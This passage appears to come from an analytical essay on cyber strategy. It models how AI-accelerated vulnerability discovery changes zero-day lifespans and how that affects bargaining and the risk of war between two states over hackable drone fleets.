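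Faster searching also puts the attacker's existing exploits at risk, because defenders can find the same flaws. Suppose AI halves the average life of a zero-day to about 3.5 years. The chance that one remains undiscovered for two years then falls from 75 to 56 per cent. But if an attacker uses AI to find three flaws instead of one, and each is discovered independently, the chance that at least one remains undiscovered is 91 per cent. On those figures, AI helps attackers who keep searching, though it leaves those who rely on an old exploit worse off.

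This has mixed effects on the risk of war. If exploits become plentiful, B can reveal one to prove that it has others, which makes a settlement easier. If each lasts only a few months, B has more reason to use them before A's next update. Much depends on how quickly A can install fixes. If A needs a year to update its stored drones, B can demonstrate an exploit and keep bargaining. If A can update the whole fleet overnight, any exploit that B reveals will stop working by the next day, so B has to choose between using it in secret and losing it.
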